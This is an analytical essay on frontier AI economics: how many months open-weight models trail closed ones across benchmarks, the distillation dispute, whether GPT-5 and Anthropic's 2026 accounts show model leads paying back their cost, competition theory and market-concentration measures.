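| Arena, front-end coding | First | None |
| Artificial Analysis Progress Index | Level with the best closed model of 23 April | 3.1 months |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Between Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
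| Epoch Capabilities Index (preliminary) | Level with closed models of February and March | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems | Below GPT-5.2 Pro | More than 7 months |

Agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the Intelligence Index, so scaling01 treats it as a measure of everyday usefulness. For its own index, Epoch AI estimates each model's capability c and each benchmark's difficulty d and slope a, so that the model's expected score is 1/(1 + e^(−a(c − d))). A model with c equal to d should score 50%. Nobody sets the weights by hand, and benchmarks with steep slopes have more influence on the result because they separate similar models well.

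Ties matter because the scores are uncertain. Kimi K3's preliminary score on Epoch AI's index was 155.5, just below the 155.9 of GPT-5.3 Codex, which OpenAI released on 5 February. The formula therefore gives 161 days, or 5.3 months. But the 90% interval for Kimi K3's score ran from 153.9 to 158.2, and GPT-5.4 Pro, released on 5 March, scored 157.7. Counting Kimi K3 and GPT-5.4 Pro as tied gives 133 days, or 4.4 months.

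Epoch AI uses a lenient rule for ties. It recalculates the index many times from random resamples of the benchmark results, and treats an open model as level with a closed one if the open model comes out ahead at least 5% of the time. That rule produced its four-month average for January to May 2026. Requiring the open model to have the higher score would have raised the average to six months.

If an index leaves out the first closed model to reach some level, T comes out too late and the lag too short. Leaving out the first open model to reach it makes the lag too long. The lag also depends slightly on the choice of release date. Raschka uses 27 July, when Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights, and using the announcement date instead would cut the Progress Index lag from 95 days to 84.

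### Reconciling the measurements of 2026

Some of the most careful measurements concern hacking, because defenders can use the lag to estimate how long they have before anyone can download a model as capable as today's best. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its results in July in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), tested the same Chinese model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported Epoch AI's figure for that model's successor, GLM-5.3.

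Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete. The best closed model could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open one could. Closed models doubled their task length every 5.5 months, so the best open model lagged by 5.5 × log₂(1.74), or 4.4 months.

| Source | Open model | Test | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| yaroslavvb, June | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Intelligence Index | 2.2 |
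| yaroslavvb, June | GLM-5.2 | Intelligence Index | 3.4 |
| Epoch AI, May | Best on each day | Capabilities Index | 4 |
| Mozilla, September | Best available | Task length | 4.4 |
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 |
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Simulated network attacks | Almost 7 |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | General ability | 6 |
| Barry, October | GLM-5.3 | Hacking index | 6 to 7 |
| CAISI, April | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General ability | 8 |

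The largest disagreement is over DeepSeek V4 Pro, which one estimate puts two months behind and another eight. Much of the difference probably arises because labs can prepare for some tests better than others. Across 17 benchmarks in 2026, open models were roughly four to six months behind on the nine with public questions, and eight to ten months behind on the eight with private ones. Epoch AI thinks open-weight developers may tune their models harder to public benchmarks. Like the private questions, a customer's own work isn't in any public test, so the longer lag is probably the better guide to how far behind open models are on that work.

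The private figure may be somewhat too high, though. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often use Chinese models through other hosts rather than the developers' own services, and some of those hosts run the models badly.

Some of the remaining spread comes from when each source measures the lag. yaroslavvb and Raschka measure it on the day an open model is released, while Epoch AI averages it over every day, including days when the best open model is getting old. If a better open model appears every two months, the daily average is a month longer than the lag at release. Adding a month to yaroslavvb's 2.2 and 3.4 months gives 3.2 and 4.4, close to Epoch AI's four.

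In hacking, the leaders jumped ahead in April with Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. AISI had found that open models lagged by six to ten months for most of 2025 and by four to seven months by mid-2026, but the later estimate relied on comparisons with models from before the jump. AISI warned that the estimate did not show whether open models could make a similar jump. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) suggests that Kimi K3 had not. On a simulated 32-step attack, it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. It never gained full control when asked to turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's engine into working attacks, while the best American models did so for about 20.

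A lab that trails overall can still lead on a single test. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a public benchmark for finding known flaws. That score beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Barry's index, which combines many tests, put the model six to seven months behind.

### Is the lag shrinking?

In June, in *Prediction*, Dborin (2026) extended the trend on the Intelligence Index and found that open models' lag would reach zero on 3 December 2026. Dborin distrusted that result and repeated the calculation for 18 separate benchmarks, which together gave a flat trend at just under five months. On 3 December, Raschka found the best open model 93 days behind. In Mozilla's data, open models' task lengths were doubling every 3.9 months. At that rate they would catch up in about 11 months, but the December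 forecast was wrong, which is a reason not to count on this one.

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue that the time to catch up has halved with each era of AI. They measured how long open models took to match the closed models that began each era. It took about a year and a half for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 8.5 months for OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, and 4.8 to 6 months for the first reliable coding agents. Three eras are few data points for a trend, and the middle figure depends on the tests they chose. On Raschka's index, DeepSeek-R1 matched o1-preview after 130 days (4.3 months), and with that figure the catch-up time did not shorten between the last two eras.

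Epoch AI's average lag instead rose slightly, from three months between 2023 and October 2025 to four in early 2026. In February, Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, also saw no real change, but with a longer lag of about six months. On balance, the evidence fits a steady lag better than a vanishing one. A reasonable working assumption is a lag of four to six months for general ability, less for popular coding tests, and eight or more for difficult work unlike any public benchmark.

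### Turnover among the leaders

In the claim about OpenAI's compute, the rival is Anthropic, another closed lab, and the leading closed labs overtake one another much faster than open-weight models catch up with them. *资本开支越大，领先窗口越短*, an article by 心怡 (2026) for the Chinese site ifeng, reports that first place on Arena's general leaderboard changed hands 21 times in 39 months. Models stayed there for less than two months on average, and the longest stay, by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, was five months.

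Changes in first place exaggerate how much of an advantage was lost, because the leaders were so close. 心怡 cites Stanford University's AI Index, which found the top four labs within 25 points of one another on Arena. With a 25-point gap, the chance that a voter prefers the higher-rated model is 1/(1 + 10^(−25/400)), or 54%. A model can therefore lose first place and still be almost as good as its replacement. Labs also displace their own older models. Still, Cloutier and colleagues calculate that OpenAI and Anthropic have recently released a new model every 51 days on average, compared with 120 days in the previous era, so a lead over the nearest rival may last only weeks.

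### Models that outsiders cannot use

Every lag above compares released models, but labs finish training before they release. The lag between the two labs' finishing dates is

Measured lag + leader's delay before release − follower's delay before release

Cloutier and colleagues assume that Anthropic finished training its Mythos model in mid-February 2026, 114 days before it released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Suppose an open-weight lab released a model that matched Fable 5 four months after that release, ten days after finishing its training. The lag measured between releases would be 122 days, but the true lag, measured between the ends of training, would be 226 days, or more than seven months.

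Z.ai probably releases its models within days of finishing training, while OpenAI and Anthropic take months, according to *GLM-5.3* (2026), an article in Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects. Chinese labs can use that time to keep improving their models, and the article gives this as probably the main reason they stay so close to the frontier. Cloutier and colleagues reply that the delay is not new, since OpenAI waited 218 days after training GPT-4 to release it. Both points can be true, because a long-standing delay makes the measured lag too short in every year but can't explain why the lag would have fallen.

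Customers cannot buy an unreleased model, so the measured lag is the right one for estimating how long a lab can charge more than its followers. The true lag matters more for research, because a lab can use its unreleased models to build the next ones.

In July, scaling01 used trend lines to forecast that Chinese models would match Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic gave selected partners access to it. Kimi K3.1 Pro may have matched it sooner. In November, seven months after the partners got access, it passed Fable 5 on the Progress Index, and scaling01 rated Fable 5 almost equal to Mythos Preview. However, the forecast used Epoch AI's index, on which Kimi K3 had looked weaker.

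### How knowledge reaches followers

Followers learn from leaders' papers, and sometimes just from seeing that a result is possible. Epoch AI gave two examples in April. Academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, although DeepMind had published limited information. After OpenAI introduced o1, several labs built reasoning models within months, some with several times less training compute.

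Staff who change jobs also take knowledge with them. Some have left OpenAI for the French lab Mistral, but higher pay draws researchers toward OpenAI and Anthropic. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year there, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Open weights help both Chinese labs, which build on one another's models, and American labs, which can study the same releases. Falling hardware prices, by contrast, help a follower because the follower trains later.

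Even a follower that learned everything on the leader's release day would need time to train, about three months for a new run by Epoch AI's estimate. Z.ai shortened this step by keeping GLM-5.2's pre-trained model and greatly extending the reinforcement learning, and released GLM-5.3 about two months after GLM-5.2. According to Interconnects, American data companies are also selling practice environments to Chinese labs, so some followers may be training on the same tasks as the leaders.

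### What distillation transfers

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In its original form, the weaker model (the student) learns to match the probabilities that the stronger model (the teacher) assigns to every possible next token. Customers of a closed model usually see only its text, so they train on that, which is less informative but still useful.

Distillation needs little data. Epoch AI notes that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1, and that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. At $15 per million output tokens, those 100 billion tokens would cost $1.5 million.

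DeepSeek trained smaller versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 on R1's outputs, and their scores show what a student model can learn from its teacher. The table gives the percentage of questions each model answered correctly on MATH, a set of competition problems, and GPQA, a test of graduate-level science.

| Model | Active parameters | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 97.3% | 71.5% |
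| Qwen, large | 32 billion | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen, medium | 7 billion | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen, small | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The medium student lost only 4.5 points in mathematics but 22.4 in science, where random guessing scores 25%. A small model can learn a way of working through problems, but it has less room to store facts. Small models are also limited in how well they learn to reason. On AIME, a harder mathematics test, the small student scored 28.9% and the teacher scored 79.8%.

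Distillation also transfers less of what a model learns through reinforcement learning, because a follower that copies only the finished answers misses the trial and error behind them. It cannot copy the leader's practice environments or the software that runs them either. Lambert therefore expects distillation to matter less as reinforcement learning takes up more of training. A follower that relies on copying is also unlikely to overtake the leader.

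### The dispute over distillation

Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in February 2026 of training on Claude's outputs. According to ignacyr's *Being second best in the AGI race just got way cheaper*, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot in July of distilling Kimi K3 from Fable 5 but offered the public no proof. Moonshot answered that the 37 days between the two releases were not enough to train such a model. It also said its gains came from its own architecture, which it had described in a public report.

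The 37 days are good evidence that Moonshot did not pre-train Kimi K3 on Fable 5's text. They are weaker evidence that it did not use Fable 5 in the last stage of training, which takes less time and data, and they do not rule out the use of earlier Claude models.

On 8 September three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. In talks with the United States in July, Chinese officials defended it as a standard technique, Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026).

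Estimates of distillation's role are divided in the same way. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. In February, Lambert attributed much of the catch-up to distillation, but by August Interconnects did not consider it the major factor. *America's Open-Model Paradox*, from the investment firm Sequoia, argues that distillation may account for a small part of a Chinese model's ability but a meaningful part of its advantage over American open models.

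The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Kimi K3's poor hacking results support the accusation. But those results would fit either a model that had copied its teacher's most visible skills or one whose developer had focused more on coding than on hacking.

Epoch AI's estimate of how much compute distillation saves can be converted into time. Epoch AI guesses, on patchy evidence, that distillation reduces the compute a follower needs several-fold, though probably not by the tenfold that would make up for the leaders' larger budgets. If distillation cuts the compute needed by a factor of k, and the cost of reaching a fixed capability falls by a factor of g each year, then a follower with a fixed budget reaches that capability ln k ÷ ln g years sooner. With k = 3 and g = 15, that is about five months, enough to double a typical lag if followers lost access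 to the leaders' outputs. The true effect is probably smaller, because the best evidence for k comes from a few benchmarks on which distillation works especially well, and because followers could raise their budgets.

Leaders can make distillation harder by hiding their models' reasoning, watching for suspicious accounts or offering their best models only to selected customers. Interconnects describes it as puzzling that American labs have not done more to stop outsiders extracting the reasoning. Sequoia expects enforcement to make large-scale distillation slower and more expensive but not end it. Limiting access to selected customers is the most reliable protection, but the lab loses sales during the few months before rivals match its model.

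## Checking whether a lead pays back its cost

A short lead can still be profitable if the lab earns enough while it lasts. A model pays for itself if

R × m × L > K

where R is the monthly revenue the model brings in, m is the gross margin (the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers), L is the length of the lead in months and K is what the lab spent on developing the model. Suppose a model costs $1 billion and brings in $400 million a month at a 50% margin. The lab gets its money back after five months, so it makes $200 million if rivals take six months to catch up and loses $200 million if they take four.

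K should include the cost of experiments, staff and data as well as the final training run. R should include only sales that the lab would have lost without the new model. Those sales are much harder to measure, because nobody sees what customers would have done otherwise.

### What GPT-5 earned

The best worked case is OpenAI's GPT-5, which Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho studied for Epoch AI in *Can AI companies become profitable?* (2026). OpenAI doesn't publish accounts for each model, so they counted all of the company's sales between the release of GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and the release of GPT-5.2 on 11 December. They estimated the costs from press reports, staff numbers and salary filings.

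| Item | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Revenue over the four months | $6 billion |
| Compute for serving customers | $4 billion |
| Gross profit | about $2 billion |
| Staff outside research, marketing, legal and office costs | $1.7 billion |
| Research and development, April to August 2025 | $5 billion |

The gross profit covered about two-fifths of the research cost. At that rate OpenAI would have needed more than ten months to recover that cost, but GPT-5 was its flagship for only four, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken it within three. To recover the cost in four months, OpenAI would have needed a gross margin of 83%, above the 70% to 80% typical of software companies.

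The margin in the table is about 30%, with a 90% interval from 25% to 45%. Epoch AI revised it in March 2026 after learning more about the cost of serving, and older copies of the study give about 50%. The conclusion holds at either margin, since a 50% margin would have brought in $3 billion.

Free users account for much of the low margin. OpenAI reportedly spent about $4.5 billion in 2025 on computing answers for paying customers and nearly as much on free users. Revenue that year was $13.1 billion, so the margin on paying customers alone was about 66%. Some of the free service acts as advertising for the paid one, and some may become a business, since OpenAI has begun showing ads to free users. But even at a 66% margin, GPT-5 would have earned $4 billion in its four months, less than the research cost.

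GPT-5 looks worse under a stricter test that counts only the revenue it added. OpenAI was taking in more than $1 billion a month before the release. If its old models could have sustained that, GPT-5 added only about $1.9 billion of revenue and $600 million of gross profit. That is surely too harsh, because without GPT-5 some customers would have left for Claude or Gemini, so the true contribution lies between $600 million and $2 billion.

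OpenAI roughly broke even on these sales before research costs. It also owed Microsoft a reported 20% of its revenue, or about $1.2 billion. Sevilla and colleagues leave out this payment because it divides OpenAI's income between two companies and reveals little about the economics of AI models. That is sensible for judging the industry, but an investor buying OpenAI's shares needs to count it.

### Spreading research over several models

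Sam Altman and Dario Amodei both say that models pay for themselves, and that their companies lose money because each new model costs much more than the last. The table shows how this could work if each model earns twice its cost in the year after the lab develops it, and development costs triple every year until the fifth, when they stop rising.

| Year | Spent on the next model | Gross profit from the last model | Result for the year |
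|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 billion | none | −$1 billion |
| 2 | $3 billion | $2 billion | −$1 billion |
| 3 | $9 billion | $6 billion | −$3 billion |
| 4 | $27 billion | $18 billion | −$9 billion |
| 5 | $27 billion | $54 billion | +$27 billion |

The annual accounts get worse for four years even though every model earns much more than it cost. So a loss in a given year does not show that a lab's models fail to pay back their cost. GPT-5 is evidence against the argument because it earned less than half of its research cost, when under the argument it should have earned twice that cost.

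A fair charge to GPT-5 excludes part of the $5 billion in research because some of that work will also help GPT-6, as critics of the figure usually point out. But it also includes part of the cost of earlier work that helped GPT-5, such as OpenAI's first reasoning models. Sevilla and colleagues assume that OpenAI's research spending was growing 2.3-fold a year. At that rate, research in the four months before the period covered by their $5.3 billion estimate (the unrounded figure) would have cost about $4 billion. If each period's research helps two generations equally, GPT-5's share is half of each period's cost, or $4.7 billion in total, which is only slightly less than $5.3 billion. If the research cost is spread over two years, the charge falls to about $3 billion. It falls to $2 billion only if the research stays useful for more than three years and its cost had been growing 2.3-fold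 a year throughout.

Some research, such as work on software for running large clusters, probably lasts that long. Much of it doesn't stay exclusive, though, since followers match a typical model within months. A lab may keep using a method for years after it stops earning anything extra from it.

Including later models doesn't recover the cost either, at least not quickly. GPT-5.2 brought in about $2 billion of gross profit in its first three months, raising the family's total to $4 billion, but the research bill rose to more than $7 billion. At the $700 million a month OpenAI was earning by February 2026, it would have needed at least four more months to cover the difference. Epoch AI still thinks it very possible that models will become profitable, because serving costs are falling and business customers are harder to lose.

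### Anthropic's accounts for 2026

Anthropic's prospectus gave outsiders the first detailed financial accounts of a frontier lab. The table combines the quarterly figures in Rijo with the first-half compute bill of $8.9 billion in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). The last column shows the ratio Anthropic calls compute efficiency, which Tully gives as 0.69 for the last quarter of 2025 and 2.08 for the second quarter of 2026. The ratios for the first and third quarters are calculated here from revenue and the compute bill.

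| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Operating result | Revenue per dollar of compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | −$1.7 billion | 1.4 |
| Second | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | +$1.0 billion | 2.1 |
| Third | $17.0 billion | about $9.9 billion | −$0.6 billion | about 1.7 |

In the second quarter, Anthropic's revenue covered all its costs. This is a harder test than the payback condition, because those costs included research on later and more expensive models. Anthropic spent 48% of its revenue on compute, so even if it had used every chip to serve customers, its gross margin would have been 52% before other serving costs. PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, had estimated a gross margin of about 44% before Anthropic published its accounts. That estimate now looks too low, unless Anthropic has large serving costs besides compute.

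The third quarter was weaker, with compute spending up 78% and revenue up only 47%. Anthropic blamed its operating loss mainly on expensive short-term compute and $2.0 billion of charges for matching employees' donations to charity. Its adjusted margin, which excludes both the donations and share-based pay, fell from 19% to 15%, Nolan reports. Excluding the donations is reasonable, since they have nothing to do with selling AI. Excluding share-based pay is harder to justify, because researchers are one of the main costs of a model and would want cash if they didn't get shares. With only the donations excluded, Anthropic made about $1.4 billion, or 8% of revenue.

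Anthropic also estimated that cheaper new versions of its models and contract discounts cost it about $600 million of revenue between the second and third quarters. Without these price cuts, revenue would have grown by $6.0 billion instead of $5.4 billion. The cuts therefore reduced growth by about a tenth, which is noticeable but far smaller than the effect of a price war.

Followers are one possible cause of the slower growth. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's models did poorly for a while compared with its rivals', and notes that customers disliked several versions of Opus while OpenAI's Astra impressed them. The summer may also be a slow season for AI use. A more worrying possibility, raised by Williams (2026) in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, is that demand for Claude Code and Anthropic's other products is nearing saturation. One quarter of data isn't enough to tell which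 explanation is right. If the cause was model quality, growth should recover when Anthropic has a better model, and the release of Claude Fable 5.2 in November makes the fourth quarter a fair test.

Azhar (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 in seven charts*, found that models no more than six months old bring in more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue. A lab in that position has to keep paying for new models to maintain its sales.

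### OpenAI's loss, and what accounts leave out

OpenAI is much further from covering its costs. The Next Web reported in November that OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter, almost three times as much as a year earlier, and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. It spent about $2.09 for every dollar of revenue. According to Cape Fear Advisors, its audited statement for 2025, which reached the public through the press, shows revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, or $2.60 for every dollar. The two ratios aren't quite comparable, since the quarterly one leaves out some costs, but they suggest that revenue is growing faster than spending. OpenAI might be in year four of the table above or it might be losing money on each model, and its accounts would look the same in both cases.

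The two labs' revenues are also hard to compare because the labs count some sales through cloud companies differently. City AM's *Anthropic files for IPO as race with OpenAI heats up* explains that Anthropic counts some of these sales in full, while OpenAI counts some after the cloud company has taken its share. Suppose a customer pays $100, the cloud company keeps $20, and computing the answers costs $40. The lab makes $40 either way, but it reports $100 in revenue and a 40% margin under the first method, and $80 in revenue and a 50% margin under the second. Profit in dollars is therefore safer to compare than revenue or margin.

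Anthropic's operating cash flow gives a better idea of how its business was doing in 2026 than its net loss, which was $80.7 billion for the first half of the year. EconoTimes attributes $72.4 billion of that loss to changes in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments, which rose because investors thought the company was worth more. Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, puts Anthropic's operating cash flow at $6.6 billion for the first nine months of 2026, compared with an outflow of $2 billion a year earlier.

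Accounts report results by company and quarter, but the payback condition applies to a single model. SemiAnalysis estimates sales by product, price tier and customer type to fill this gap, but the accuracy of those estimates depends on its guesses about who uses what. Accounts also contain little information about the future. For example, most of the compute Anthropic has promised to buy will appear as a cost only in later years. Accounts cannot show why customers paid either, so a profit could come from a better model, a chip shortage or customers who find it hard to switch.

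### What theory predicts for prices

Economists have three standard answers to whether rivals with similar products can earn a profit, depending on what limits competition. In the examples below, three labs each spend $1 to serve a million tokens, and customers would buy 10 − P units at a price of P dollars per million tokens.

The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand considered firms that sell identical products and compete on price. If one lab charges $3, another can charge $2.99 and take every customer. The labs keep undercutting each other until the price falls to the marginal cost of $1, where none of them earns anything towards the cost of training. The result is the same with three labs or only two.

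In Cournot competition, as in Schmalensee's model, firms choose quantities instead of prices. With N firms and a marginal cost of c, the price in this example is (10 + N × c) ÷ (N + 1), or $3.25 for three labs. The model suits industries where capacity takes a long time to build. In 1983 David Kreps and José Scheinkman showed that firms that first commit to capacity and then compete on price can end up at the Cournot price, because a firm with no spare capacity gains nothing by undercutting. Labs that reserve data centres years ahead are in roughly that position.

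Products may also differ in quality. If one lab's model is worth $2 more per million tokens to customers than its rivals' models, that lab can charge just under $3 while its rivals can charge only $1. The extra profit lasts only as long as the lead. Models can differ without one being better for everybody. If Claude suits programmers and Gemini suits people who work with video, both labs can charge their own customers more than cost.

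| Competition among three labs | Price per million tokens | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|
| Identical models, plenty of capacity (Bertrand) | $1.00 | 0% |
| Identical models, limited capacity (Cournot) | $3.25 | 69% |
| One model worth $2 more, plenty of capacity | just under $3.00 for the leader, $1.00 for the others | 67% for the leader, 0% for the others |

Margins that depend on limited capacity are fragile. In the Cournot case, the three labs sell 6.75 units in total. If their combined capacity grew by a third, to 9 units, the price would have to fall to $1 for them to sell all of it. A glut could push the price even lower, because a lab that has already promised to pay for its chips saves almost nothing by leaving them idle. For such a lab, the marginal cost of an answer is close to zero in a glut, but in a shortage it is whatever someone else would pay for the same chips.

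### The commodity trap

In *Up the Stack* (July 2026), the Princeton scholars Narayanan and Kapur expect Bertrand's result. They argue that selling access to models comes unusually close to his assumptions. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have models of similar quality, and hundreds of public benchmarks let customers see this. The labs spend similar amounts on training, can change prices at any time, and serve the whole world, so none has a local monopoly as railways did. Collusion is unlikely while cheaper open-weight models compete with them. Software that sends requests to any supplier's model makes switching easy.

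Narayanan and Kapur also looked at six industries with high capital costs: railways, electricity, telecoms, cloud computing, chip manufacturing and airlines. In most of them, competition or regulation eventually left the firms that built the capacity with thin margins. Telecoms companies expanded capacity enormously in the late 1990s, prices crashed, and about $2 trillion of stock-market value disappeared. Cloud computing and chip manufacturing were the exceptions, because cloud companies made it costly for customers to leave and TSMC achieved a near-monopoly in the most advanced chips. They acknowledge that their colleague Mihir Kshirsagar blames regulation, not competition, for the poor returns of railways, electricity and telecoms. If Kshirsagar is right, those cases are weak evidence about AI, which is regulated far more lightly.

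One of their calculations overstates the problem. They assume that the industry invests $4 trillion to $8 trillion, earns a net margin of 5% and must recover the money in five years, which would take $16 trillion to $32 trillion of revenue a year. But net margin is normally calculated after subtracting depreciation, which spreads the cost of equipment over the years it is used. A firm that earns any net profit has therefore already covered that year's share of the cost of its chips. To write off the investment over five years, the industry would need revenue of $0.8 trillion to $1.6 trillion a year, plus enough to cover its other costs. That is still at least 12 times Anthropic's third-quarter sales pace, so their doubts remain reasonable.

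SemiAnalysis takes the opposite view. Narayanan and Kapur summarise it as the claim that scarce compute will let labs sustain high gross margins, and reply that the scarcity is temporary. Chip rents rose during 2026 and demand has been growing faster than supply, which supports SemiAnalysis. But a shortage benefits whoever controls the scarce chips, and often that isn't a lab. Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute, for example, fell in the third quarter when it had to rent extra chips at high prices. Scarcity supports a lab's margin only on capacity it secured before prices rose.

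Amodei's account is harder to reconcile with the commodity trap, because the two agree about the present and disagree about what happens when spending stops growing. Both hold that labs now earn a margin on each model and spend more than that margin on the next. In the table of yearly results, the lab makes $27 billion in year five, because it still earns double the cost of a model but no longer pays for a bigger one. Narayanan and Kapur expect rivals to catch up at that point and prices to fall towards the cost of serving, in which case the lab would not make that profit.

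A lag that stays at four to six months offers some support for Amodei, since the leader can charge a premium for as long as it keeps releasing better models. But if progress slowed so much that customers no longer noticed a six-month lead, the premium would vanish even if the lag stayed the same. The evidence from 2026 can't settle this, because nobody has stopped increasing spending yet. The best early sign would be how labs' prices for access to their models change if chip rents fall. If those prices fell as fast as rents, that would mean scarcity was supporting the labs' margins, whereas steady prices would mean something else was.

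### Separating compute and data from other sources of profit

Narayanan and Kapur expect the labs to survive by selling products built on their models, which customers find harder to leave than the models themselves. A lab could then earn high returns for years without any lasting advantage in compute or data, so an evaluator has to work out how much of its profit comes from compute, data and customer lock-in.

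Suppose a lab charges $10 per million tokens and a competing open-weight model sells for $5, so the lab's premium is $5. To estimate how much of that is for better answers, the evaluator can show customers answers from both models without saying which is which, and ask how much more they would pay for the better ones. Suppose they say $2. If customers choosing their first supplier pay $3 more when they know the names, the additional $1 is for brand and trust. Only existing customers pay the remaining $2, which therefore measures the cost of switching.

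If the lab sells 400 trillion tokens before rivals match its model, its gross profit is $2.4 billion. The model cost $1 billion to develop, so it easily meets the payback condition. But only $800 million of the profit comes from the model's better answers, so the lead in quality does not pay for itself. Even that $800 million may owe more to good researchers than to chips or private data. This split of the profit is approximate, because a lab whose models fell far behind would soon lose its reputation and loyal customers too.

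Outsiders rarely have data this good, but some comparisons come close. One is between the prices different hosts charge for the same open-weight model. Neither training compute nor training data can explain a gap like the one between Amazon and Crusoe, because both serve the same model.

Bundling is harder to see because the price of the AI is included in the price of another product. Microsoft puts its Copilot assistant into its office software, and Google does the same with Gemini in Workspace. To a company that already pays for either package, the AI appears to cost nothing extra, and a lab with no office software has to compete with that price. The test is how many people use the assistant when they have to choose it and pay for it separately. OpenAI has a similar advantage among consumers. ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users at the end of 2025, and Sevilla and colleagues estimate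 that ads could bring in $2 billion to $15 billion a year without any growth in users. That income would come from the size of its audience, so much of it could continue after a rival released a better model.

Contracts can also hold customers, though so far they hold few of Anthropic's. Kahn reports that about $13.1 billion of its first-half revenue, roughly 80%, came from businesses that pay according to use. Anthropic has been offering them cheaper tokens in exchange for non-cancellable multi-year deals with a minimum spend. Some of the $600 million in price reductions was therefore given in return for these commitments, so not all of it reflects pressure from rivals. Such deals may not hold customers for long, because large buyers ask, before they sign, for the right to move their work elsewhere, and competition authorities can easily spot a restrictive contract.

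Evidence on whether customers leave is mixed. *How 100 Enterprise CIOs Are Building and Buying Gen AI in 2025*, a survey by the venture capital firm a16z, found that 37% of the chief information officers were using five or more models, up from 29% a year earlier. This seems to fit Bertrand's model, in which buyers can move their spending overnight. But Menlo Ventures' *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update* found that only 11% of the teams it surveyed had changed supplier in the past year, while 66% had moved to a newer model from the same supplier. Companies seem to use several models for different jobs but keep each job with the same supplier. Both surveys are more than a year old, and both firms invest in AI companies (Menlo in Anthropic), so a newer and more independent survey would be very useful.

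Anthropic's own figures fit the second survey better. Rijo quotes a net revenue retention of about 900%, which means customers from a year earlier now spend about nine times as much. Total revenue grew about twelvefold over the year, so if the measure covers all its customers, about three-quarters of third-quarter revenue came from people who were already buying a year before. They had moved to newer models, mostly without leaving Anthropic. It is less clear that they stayed because leaving was costly, since Anthropic's models were also among the best available for coding during most of that year.

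Switching costs may grow as customers hand over more of their work. A company that uses an AI agent for months builds up stored conversations, indexed documents, custom instructions and routines that rely on it, and would have to rebuild them if it switched. Narayanan and Kapur think the most extreme case would be a "digital worker" that takes part in every team and comes to hold the company's unwritten knowledge. Staff may also lose the skill to do the work unaided, or get attached to a particular model, as ChatGPT users did with GPT-4o, which OpenAI brought back after they protested. Where quality is hard to judge even afterwards, as with legal advice, buyers rely on reputation and give less weight to price.

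Switching costs also change the payback condition, because a lab can keep earning from customers after its lead ends. Suppose a six-month lead wins customers who bring in $100 million of gross profit a month, and 5% of the remaining customers leave each month once rivals catch up. The lab earns $600 million during the lead and another $2 billion afterwards (100 ÷ 0.05). A model that cost $1.5 billion would not pay back during the lead, but would once later profit is included. However, the lab has to keep releasing models good enough to retain those customers, and the cost of those models should be counted too.

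## Measuring concentration in chips, data centres and models

If compute or data protects a small group of firms together, the same firms should keep most of the market. Concentration figures measure how few firms hold most of it. They are quick to calculate once someone has decided which firms belong in the market, but that decision often affects the result more than the shares do.

### The two measures

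The four-firm share is the combined market share of the four largest firms. It can hide large differences in their sizes. It is 80% whether each firm holds 20% or one holds 65% and the other three hold 5% each.

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) squares each firm's percentage share and adds the squares, so large firms count for much more. The four equal firms contribute 1,600 points and the unequal ones 4,300. The maximum is 10,000, for a market with one firm. Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same HHI.

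The Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, part of the 2023 US merger guidelines, classes a market with an HHI above 1,800 as highly concentrated. A market split equally among five firms (2,000) meets that definition, but one split among six (1,667) does not. The authorities presume that a merger is illegal if it raises the HHI by more than 100 points and either leaves the market above 1,800 or creates a firm with more than 30% of it. The companies can try to rebut the presumption. A merger of firms with shares of a% and b% adds 2ab points, so a firm with 20% that buys one with 5% adds 200.

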